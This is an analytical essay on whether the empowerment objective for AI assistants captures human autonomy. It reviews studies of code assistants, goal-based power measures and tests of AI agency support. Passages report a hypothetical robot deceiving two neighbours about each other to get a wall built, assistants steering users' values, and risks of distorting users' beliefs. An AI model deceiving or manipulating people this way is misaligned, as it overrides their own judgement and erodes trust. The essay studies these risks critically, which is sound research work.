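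With a threshold of 0.32, the continuation ends before its combined probability drops below about 0.80. Suppose a programmer has started a line that loops through a list of numbers. The next three tokens only finish the line, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, which multiply to 0.85. The fourth token begins the instruction for what to do with each number. Many instructions are possible here, so the model gives the programmer's actual choice a probability of only 0.30. Including it would lower the combined probability to 0.25, so the algorithm stops after the third token.

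Entropy is linked to empowerment because mutual information can't be greater than entropy. If anyone could predict what the programmer will type next, that text has little entropy and so carries little information about the rest of the program. The assistant can then write it for her and leave her to type the parts where her choices may have more influence.

But text can be hard to predict without having much influence. A programmer may call a variable "total" or "result", and the program will work the same either way. The algorithm will sometimes stop for a choice like this because it detects unpredictability, not importance. It also relies on a language model's predictions, which may differ from what this programmer would write. If her plan is unusual, the assistant may confidently complete the usual one instead.

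### The programmers' preferences

Ellis and colleagues tested the assistant with 18 people, who each worked on one of two Python problems. Participants first had up to 25 minutes without help, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was a language model trained with the algorithm, and the other was the same model without this training, with its suggestions limited to 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which during the session.

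| | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of the 18 participants, 78 per cent said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more. The reported *p*-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.03. Sixty-one per cent found its suggestions more relevant, but this majority was not statistically significant.

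The empowerment assistant's acceptance rate was 31 per cent higher in relative terms, but participants still rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant. Because the empowerment assistant made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, the averages imply that a typical participant accepted about 17 from it and 21 from the other. People may have preferred it simply because its suggestions were fewer and shorter. A better comparison would have been an assistant that wrote equally short suggestions but stopped at arbitrary points. The study also set the threshold at 4, which allows the combined probability to fall to one in sixteen, so the assistant often continued well past the text that was nearly certain.

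Simulations provide some evidence that brevity is not the whole explanation. Ellis and colleagues had a second language model play the programmer on 554 competition problems and compared several assistants, including some with short or randomly chosen suggestion lengths. In one comparison, the simulated programmer solved 17.6 per cent of the problems with the empowerment assistant and 7.0 per cent with an assistant trained to supply the next 20 tokens. The abstract reports an average improvement of 192 per cent over a trained baseline, but the detailed results show an average of about 107 per cent over the 20-token assistant, ranging from 31 to 191 per cent across six pairs of models. The closest result was against an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens, with success rates of 21.8 and 19.8 per cent, too close to separate given the margin of error.

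The questionnaire did not measure felt autonomy. Participants reported which assistant was more relevant, which needed more deletion and which they would rather use, and could add notes to each answer. They were not asked whether the finished program felt like their own work or whether they had felt pressure to accept suggestions. A programmer may have preferred the empowerment assistant because it let her write the program as she wanted, or because it gave her less to read.

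## Whether empowerment confuses autonomy with control

The claim that empowerment confuses autonomy with control over outcomes can mean that the definition of empowerment equates the two, that researchers write as if it did, or that an assistant built to maximise empowerment would fail to protect people's autonomy.

Empowerment is defined as the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to later states. The formula does not refer to autonomy or motives, so the definition does not equate autonomy with control. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv subtitled one of their 2005 papers "A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control", which is an accurate description of empowerment. Later research writing about empowerment, and the way an assistant would use it, are harder to defend.

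### "Autonomy" in papers on AI

In their abstract, Du and colleagues write that their objective "preserves the person's autonomy and ability to achieve any eventual state". They may only mean that the assistant doesn't take over. Their lunar lander experiment belongs to the field robotics researchers call "shared autonomy", in which a person and a program steer the same device, so "autonomy" there refers to who steers. Read this way, the quotation is about independence and control over outcomes.

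Readers will be misled if they take "autonomy" in the psychological sense and assume that the evidence about autonomy and wellbeing applies to empowerment. Du and colleagues did not measure motives, even in the survey questions they labelled "autonomy". Studies that link endorsement with wellbeing therefore don't show that people with more empowerment would be happier.

Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, explicitly treats autonomy as control and attributes this view to self-determination theory. He argues that designers of recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, news or products to show people, need a way to measure respect for autonomy. Citing Ryan and Deci's 2006 article, he writes that the theory defines autonomy as "having flexibility and control over processes and outcomes". But in that article Ryan and Deci define autonomy as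 regulation by the self, and accept that someone with only one option can be autonomous.

Varshney then suggests giving a recommender system's users the Index of Autonomous Functioning, which doesn't match this definition because it measures endorsement and pressure, not control over outcomes. For example, a man might have dozens of settings for his video feed and still spend two hours a night on it out of habit, wishing he had gone to bed. He has plenty of autonomy by the definition, but he probably wouldn't score high on the questionnaire.

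Varshney asks whether researchers could express respect for autonomy in a mathematical form that needs no tests on people, and leaves the question open. He does not discuss empowerment, but it fits his definition rather well, so a definition this loose could lead designers to the wrong objective.

Two papers aren't enough to show that the field habitually confuses autonomy with control. In *What does it mean for AI systems to respect human autonomy?*, Sahlgren and Laitinen observe that people who write about AI ethics often mention autonomy but rarely discuss it in detail, which would make the confusion easy. But *Human Autonomy at Risk?* clearly separates autonomy-as-authenticity (roughly, whether a person's values are her own) from autonomy-as-agency (roughly, whether she can act on them). Empowerment concerns agency in this sense. The criticism is fair when applied to particular sentences,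 but not to everyone who works on empowerment.

### The argument from motives

The argument that empowerment does not measure autonomy has three premises:

1. Whether a person acts autonomously depends on how she stands to the motives she acts from.
2. Her empowerment depends only on how her possible actions affect later states.
3. Two people can have the same possible actions, with the same effects, and stand differently to their motives.

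If all three are true, two people can have the same number of bits while only one of them acts autonomously.

Self-determination theorists accept the premise about motives by definition, but some philosophers think autonomy requires more. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that autonomy also requires an adequate range of options. He imagined a man who falls into a pit and spends the rest of his life there, with enough food but able to decide only things like when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. If Raz is right, having options is part of autonomy, not only a way to protect it.

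This doesn't make empowerment a good measure of autonomy. Even if motives are only one part of autonomy, two people with the same options can differ in that part, and so in how autonomous they are. Counting options is also a poor way to judge whether they are adequate, as the man in the pit shows. If he faces three yes-or-no choices with distinguishable results, he can bring about eight different states and has 3 bits of empowerment, more than a woman with four doors to choose from.

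The premise about empowerment is true of the formula, but a designer has to decide what counts as a state and what counts as a possible action, and either decision could bring motives in. If the states include a person's feelings, her empowerment rises when she can influence her moods, but it still reflects how many moods she can bring about, not whether she endorses the motive she acts on. If a woman is too frightened ever to open three of the four doors, and the designer removes them from her possible actions, her fear lowers her empowerment from 2 bits to 0. But love would lower the score in the same way for a mother who could never bring herself to leave her baby alone, and she would not want that option back. Frankfurt called such limits volitional necessities and thought they could express what a person most cares about.

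Effective empowerment, the version based on what people actually do, reflects their motives only when those motives change their behaviour. A woman who always uses the front door scores zero, whether she does it because she loves the garden or because she dreads the other doors.

As an example of the premise about two people, imagine two law students with the same abilities, income and opportunities. One finds law fascinating, and the other studies because a day off makes her feel worthless. They could do all the same things with the same results. Some people keep going on guilt for decades, but guilt may eventually exhaust the second student and reduce what she can do. A calculation that looked years ahead might then give her a lower score, but it would give the same score to a contented student who was going to fall ill.

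The argument shows only that empowerment and autonomy don't always go together. People with more options may well find it easier to act willingly, as the young Belgians who had left their parents' homes seemed to. A designer might therefore accept empowerment as a rough substitute for autonomy, but a correlation found in ordinary life can disappear when an assistant maximizes one of the two.

### Fines, vows and delegation

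The cases in the table are invented, but the number of bits in each follows from the definition of empowerment.

| Invented case | Empowerment | Does she endorse her motive? |
|---|---|---|
| Four doors, and she uses the front one because she likes the garden | 2 bits | Yes |
| Four doors with a fine for using three of them, and she uses the fourth to avoid paying | 2 bits | No |
| One door, which she would have chosen anyway | 0 bits | Yes |
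| Her doctor chooses among four treatments, and she can overrule him until it starts | 2 bits | Depends why she lets him choose |
| Her doctor chooses, and she has signed away the right to overrule him | 0 bits after signing | Depends why she signed |

The fines don't change the woman's empowerment over one step, because she can still reach four different places, but they can lower it over two. Suppose each door opens onto a different square, where she can stay or take a bus to one of seven towns, and no two squares have a town in common. She has enough money for one ticket. Without fines, she can end up in 4 × 8 = 32 places, which is 5 bits. If a fine uses up her bus money, she can't leave the three squares behind the fined doors, so she can reach only 8 + 3 = 11 places, or 3.46 bits.

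An assistant that looked two steps ahead would therefore have a reason to cancel the fines, but that reason would be the money she loses, not the pressure on her. If all four doors had a toll of the same size, she could reach only four places, and her empowerment over two steps would be 2 bits. That is lower than with the fines, even though the toll doesn't push her towards any one door. If she were rich, the fines would not reduce her empowerment.

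A threat can even raise empowerment. Suppose two of her four doors lead to the same corridor, so she can reach only three places and has 1.58 bits of empowerment. If someone fines her for using one of those two doors, and her bank balance counts as part of the state, the two doors now lead to different states and her empowerment rises to 2 bits.

In the case with one door, an assistant that maximised empowerment would unlock other doors. That would do her no harm, and it would protect her if she changed her mind. But some people want fewer options. A gambler may ask a casino to bar him, and Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast. If Odysseus could steer the ship in eight directions when free, being tied up reduced his empowerment over it from 3 bits to zero, so an assistant that maximised his empowerment would cut the ropes.

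Looking further ahead would not help, because empowerment is the maximum over every way of using the available actions, including never using some of them. Removing an action therefore cannot raise empowerment unless other people respond to the removal, as a bank does when it lends to a borrower who has signed a contract. Odysseus had himself tied up because he knew he would not sail calmly past the Sirens, but the calculation still includes that among the things he could do untied.

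Empowerment measures autonomy best in cases of delegation. A patient who can overrule her doctor can still bring about any of the four treatments, so she loses no bits of empowerment by relying on him. Someone who measures autonomy by empowerment therefore doesn't confuse it with independence, whereas designers do when they count only the tasks a disabled person completes alone. Empowerment is quite close to what Jang and colleagues call relational sovereignty. A woman who can tell her personal assistants when to come has more empowerment than one whose agency decides for her, however kind the agency is.

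A patient who signs away the right to overrule her doctor has zero empowerment over her treatment, even if she signed gladly. Patients who have a general anaesthetic give up all control for a few hours, and most of them endorse doing so. A patient who could overrule her doctor but is afraid of offending him still has full empowerment, which is 2 bits if she can choose among four treatments. An assistant guided by empowerment would encourage arrangements that people can reverse, which is usually good advice, but its objective would give it no reason to find out whether the patient was afraid.

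### Clearing the path or carrying the person

Du and colleagues describe a person trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could move the objects, leaving the person as the main actor, or it could carry the person. The researchers accept that either may be appropriate, depending on the context, but they want assistants to amplify human abilities, not replace them. They say their robot clears a path so that people can reach the goal on their own.

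Whether empowerment favours clearing the path depends on what else the robot can do. Suppose the hallway has eight rooms, three on the person's side of the blockage and five beyond it. If the robot clears the path, the person can reach all eight rooms and has 3 bits of empowerment. If it carries them past the blockage and leaves, they can reach only the five rooms beyond it and have 2.32 bits. But if it will carry them to any room they name, they can reach all eight and have 3 bits. Empowerment therefore gives the robot a reason not to leave the person on the far side, but no reason to prefer clearing the path to carrying them on request.

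People may care a great deal about that difference. A woman recovering from a hip operation may want to walk to regain her strength. A man at the end of a night shift might gladly be carried, and if the robot clears the path and waits, he gets independence he didn't ask for. Another man might let the robot carry him because a queue has formed behind him, and feel humiliated. A designer could count "arrived on foot" and "arrived by robot" as different states, but that would only add a bit of empowerment for being able to choose. It would not indicate which one the person wants, or whether a person who accepts a lift feels pressured into it.

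The simplest solution is for the robot to ask. Asking would support autonomy in the theory's sense because it takes the person's perspective seriously. But the idea of asking comes from thinking about the person's motives, and a robot that maximised the number of reachable rooms would not need to ask.

### The case for leaving motives out

Defenders of empowerment can argue that it is meant to measure control, so its failure to measure autonomy is not a flaw. On this view, an assistant that raises empowerment supports a person's need for competence, while other safeguards protect their autonomy.

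Empowerment only approximately matches competence and is better understood as an opportunity for it. A person in the hallway has 3 bits of empowerment if a robot will carry them anywhere, but they exercise no skill. Someone who doesn't know that the doors are unlocked won't feel effective, even though a calculation based on states of the world would count every door as available to them.

A stronger defence of empowerment is that assistants are bad at guessing what people want, and would probably be worse at guessing why they want it. An observer who saw only the cars stopping for a school bus could not tell which drivers endorsed the law. If an assistant decided that a deferential wife did not really endorse her life, it might start working against her stated wishes. An empowerment assistant avoids this judgement by giving her more options and leaving her to decide whether to use them.

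Rewarding an assistant for people's endorsement could also be dangerous. The easiest way to raise endorsement may be to change the person, as the commune does when it makes a lonely man want to obey. An assistant rewarded for empowerment gains nothing by making people content with a single option. This is probably the best reason for designers to keep people's motives out of an assistant's objective, even though those motives matter to the people it serves.

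But an assistant can still change a person's motives when the measure leaves them out. Suppose it persuades a woman with four doors that a decent person would only use the front one. All the doors still open, so her empowerment stays at 2 bits. If she had sometimes used the other doors, her effective empowerment would fall to zero, so that measure would at least register a loss. But the assistant could also raise her effective empowerment to 2 bits by nagging her to use all four doors equally often, when she simply likes the front one best.

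The criticism that an empowerment assistant would fail to protect autonomy is therefore partly right. Such an assistant has reason to preserve people's ability to leave, change their minds and overrule it, which helps protect them when they stop endorsing what they are doing. But it has no consistent reason to avoid pressuring them in ways that leave their options open.

### Adding goals to the measure

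Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, criticise empowerment for a different omission. They think that power is the ability to attain goals, and that the number of distinguishable states a person can reach is a poor guide to it. They propose a measure of goal-attainment capability instead. A goal is a set of states of the world in which the person has what she wants. Her capability *C* for goal *g* in state *s* is 1 if *s* already satisfies the goal. Otherwise,

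*C*(*s*, *g*) = *γ* × average of *C*(*s*′, *g*)

where the average runs over the states *s*′ that might come next if she pursued the goal, and *γ*, between 0 and 1, is a discount for delay. If everything ends before she reaches the goal, her capability is zero. With *γ* at 0.9, a goal she is certain to reach in two steps has a capability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If she has only a half chance of reaching it in two steps and will otherwise never do so, her capability is about 0.41.

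The robot does not know which goal she actually has, and does not try to guess. It considers many goals she might have and relies on a model of how people behave when they pursue each one. It then combines her capabilities into a measure of individual power, in bits:

*I*(*s*) = log<sub>2</sub> Σ *C*(*s*, *g*)<sup>*ζ*</sup>

The sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent *ζ* is greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more, and Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. Ignoring delay, a woman who is certain to attain whichever of two goals she pursues has log<sub>2</sub> (1 + 1), or 1 bit. If she has a 50% chance of attaining whichever of four goals she pursues, she has log<sub>2</sub> (4 × 0.25), or 0 bits.

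Because the measure uses a model of what people would actually do, it can allow for mistakes. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that decides how many options to offer a person who is more likely to pick the wrong one when there are more of them. With one plausible setting for how error-prone she is, she picks what she wants about 60 per cent of the time from six options and 28 per cent of the time from twenty. Her individual power is about 1.09 bits with six options and 0.65 with twenty, so the robot would offer her about six. Her empowerment would rise from 2.58 bits with six options to 4.32 with twenty, because it is calculated as if she made the best possible use of her options.

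For similar reasons, the robot would sometimes ask people to confirm an order before it did something irreversible. In one example, people give the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, and the robot does best by asking for confirmation once. It might also leave Odysseus tied up if its model predicts that he would steer for the rocks even when he was trying to get home, because the ropes would make him more capable of getting there.

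Adding goals fixes some of the problems with empowerment, but the measure still leaves out endorsement. It captures how well a person would do *if* she pursued a goal, and someone can manipulate her into pursuing different goals without changing that. Suppose the commune leaves its gate unlocked. The lonely man would get home easily if going home were his goal, so his capability for it is high. The measure does not take into account that the commune has made sure it isn't his goal. Likewise, a law student driven by shame has the same capability for good grades as one who loves the subject.

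Heitzig and Potham also predict that their robot might sometimes deceive people. Suppose two neighbours would each help to build a wall only if they expected the other to help. The robot could make the wall more likely by convincing each neighbour that the other would help, whether or not that was true. They would get their wall, but they might reject their reason for building it if they knew the truth. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot when people's beliefs about one another differ from its own model. They also suggest making the robot plan for a small chance that it will start to behave randomly or even reduce people's power, which is meant to discourage people from depending on it.

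These predictions come from simple models and informal reasoning, because the robot has not yet been tested with real people. Heitzig and Potham expect their formulas to miss some important aspects of power, so they want the robot to maximise the resulting scores only softly, choosing higher-scoring actions more often but not always. The same caution would be sensible when maximising empowerment.

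### Nine bits and no way to get what you want

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) relate the goal-based measure to empowerment through goal revelation, the amount an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. The observer learns 2 bits if the person has one of four equally likely goals and each leads to a different outcome, but nothing if the outcome is the same whatever she wants.

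They prove a chain of bounds:

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information her actual actions carry ≤ empowerment

When a person can reliably attain whatever she pursues, different goals must lead to different outcomes, so high individual power guarantees a minimum of goal revelation. This assumes that the possible goals are equally likely and that no course of events satisfies two of them. A goal can affect the world only through what the person does, so the outcome cannot contain more information about her goal than her actions put into it. Empowerment is the most information her actions could put into the outcome, across all the ways she could use them. Her actual behaviour is one of those ways, so it cannot exceed that maximum.

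A person can have a great deal of empowerment and still be unable to attain anything she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with a board of seven switches and four possible goals that are unrelated to the switches. A robot can make either the switches or the goals respond to the person, but not both, and she has three steps in which to act. If the switches respond, she can flip one of the seven or do nothing at each step, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences of events, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the goals respond, she can reach one of the four at the first, second or third step, or reach none, which allows 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits.

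| What responds to her | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals she can attain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | None of the four |
| The four goals | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | All four |

A robot that maximised her empowerment would give her the switches. These figures count whole courses of events. Klyubin and colleagues originally counted only the states an agent can end up in, but the ranking is the same by that measure. In three steps she can reach 64 arrangements of the switches, or 6 bits, compared with five end states, or 2.32 bits, when the goals respond. A longer board would make the gap as large as one likes.

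The example is artificial, but real surroundings also contain many things that people can change but don't care about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention that people want a room to be clean and don't care where each speck of dust goes. The example also contradicts Du and colleagues' claim that raising empowerment preserves people's ability to achieve any state, at least as a general rule.

Goal revelation has its own weakness, which is that it can stay high even when a person never gets what she wants. Suppose she wants one of two things, and an interface delivers the one she wants 90 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the two controls and she doesn't adapt, she will always get the wrong thing or nothing, but goal revelation remains 0.9 bits because an observer who knew about the swap could still work out what she wanted. A real person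 would probably notice and press the other button, but the analysis assumes her behaviour stays the same.

In 50,000 randomly generated situations without irrelevant switches or swapped controls, empowerment and goal revelation picked out the same best situation only 57.8 per cent of the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a language model carried out the derivations and wrote the code, and that other instances of it checked the results, though the example with the switches is simple enough to check by hand. They do not claim that any of the measures would be a safe objective for an AI system on its own.

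Every quantity in the chain starts from a goal the person already has or might have. If her father has bullied her into one of the four goals, she can still attain it and an observer can still tell that she is pursuing it, so goal revelation and goal-attainment capability would be as high as if she had chosen the goal wholeheartedly.

### Tests of assistants' behaviour

Some researchers have looked more directly at whether AI systems respect what people value. In *Supporting Human Autonomy in AI Systems* (2020), Calvo, Peters and colleagues, including Ryan, argue that responsible AI requires designers to understand human autonomy. They note that digital technology affects autonomy in complex and inconsistent ways. Their framework for ethical enquiry can help designers ask better questions, but it does not give a score.

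In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) score AI assistants on their support for human agency. They define agency as the capacity to shape one's future wilfully by acting in one's environment, which combines control over outcomes with something closer to volition. They test whether an assistant asks clarifying questions, avoids manipulating values, corrects misinformation, leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning, and maintains social boundaries. For each of these six behaviours, one language model wrote 500 simulated requests and another marked the answers of 25 assistants, deducting points for faults.

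The test of value manipulation comes closest to autonomy. A simulated user has to choose between an unusual value she has stated and a conventional benefit such as money. For example, she might want to take the worse-paid of two jobs because the company's name is a palindrome. An assistant scores well if it helps her act on her value and badly if it steers her towards the money. The average score was 42.1 per cent. Anthropic's models supported agency most across the six behaviours but scored lowest on this one, at 25.1 per cent.

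Sturgeon and colleagues chose strange values because political or religious ones might have triggered the assistants' safety rules. This makes the test cleaner, but it reveals little about whether a value is the user's own. A woman who says she must become a doctor may be repeating what her parents want. Helping her fill in the application respects what she said, but an assistant may do more for her autonomy by asking what attracts her to medicine.

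The test on important decisions is closer to a measure of independence. The simulated user asks the assistant to make a major decision, such as whether to quit a job, explains why she wants it to decide, and says she will act on the answer. The assistant loses points if it decides for her. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that current assistants are not reliable enough to make such decisions after one short exchange, which is a reasonable worry about competence. But people can have good reasons for delegating a decision, and the assistant is scored the same whether the user has such reasons or is asking out of panic.

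The scores also have practical limits. Each test is a single message from a simulated user, so it can't detect pressure that builds up over weeks. Newer assistants have replaced the ones tested. Human raters often disagreed about the answers, and the marking model's scores agreed only moderately with the raters' average. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to try to maximise the scores.

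### Authenticity in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of real users, comes closer to the idea of endorsement. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values.

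Disempowerment in Sharma and colleagues' sense is very different from a lack of empowerment in the formal sense, despite the similar name. They say that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts from his own values, though his formal empowerment might be close to 0 bits. Conversely, they do not count someone as empowered if she acts effectively on values that result from coercion or manipulation, however many bits she has. They also say that deference is not disempowering in itself. A doctor could disempower a patient, because he controls her treatment and much of what she knows about it, but whether he does so depends on whether he acts in what she considers her best interest.

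Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because conversations rarely reveal people's deeper values. A language model rated how far the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgements for them, or take over actions that express their values. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in some areas, reaching about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. For example, some users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send its messages almost word for word.

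The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, for instance when users regretted sending a message Claude had written and said it "wasn't me". These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following an assistant's advice may never go back and tell it.

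The study detected no cases in which an assistant had distorted someone's value judgements. This may be reassuring, but a method that relies on regret would be expected to miss such cases. A user who came to share the assistant's values would have no complaint, just as the deferential wife may have none. The method works best for detecting people who kept enough of their own values to notice the conflict.

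Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment also had more "thumbs up" ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people's short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, or that many people like to defer. Either way, a developer could not use approval as a substitute for endorsement. The same problem could affect Varshney's proposal to train recommender systems on human feedback about autonomy, because a system trained to earn good answers to a questionnaire may learn to please people instead of respecting what they value.

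Authenticity as Sharma and colleagues define it is still not quite the same as autonomy. It includes having accurate beliefs, but a person can wholeheartedly endorse an action based on a mistake. The definition may also count actions driven by guilt as authentic. Sharma and colleagues describe values as guiding principles that consistently shape how people judge things, and hard work is such a principle for the law student who feels too guilty to take a day off. By this definition, an assistant that helped her study through the weekend would be helping her act on her values, but self-determination theorists would still call her motivation controlled.

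The largest gap concerns willing reliance. The rating scale for delegated actions rises as a user hands over more decisions, so a man who gladly lets an assistant plan his meals, exercise and holidays could get the same rating as one who no longer trusts himself to decide anything. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that only the second man may be worse off, which is why they use the word "potential". To tell the two apart, someone would have to ask them why they rely on the assistant, as Van Petegem and colleagues asked Belgian teenagers why they relied on their parents.
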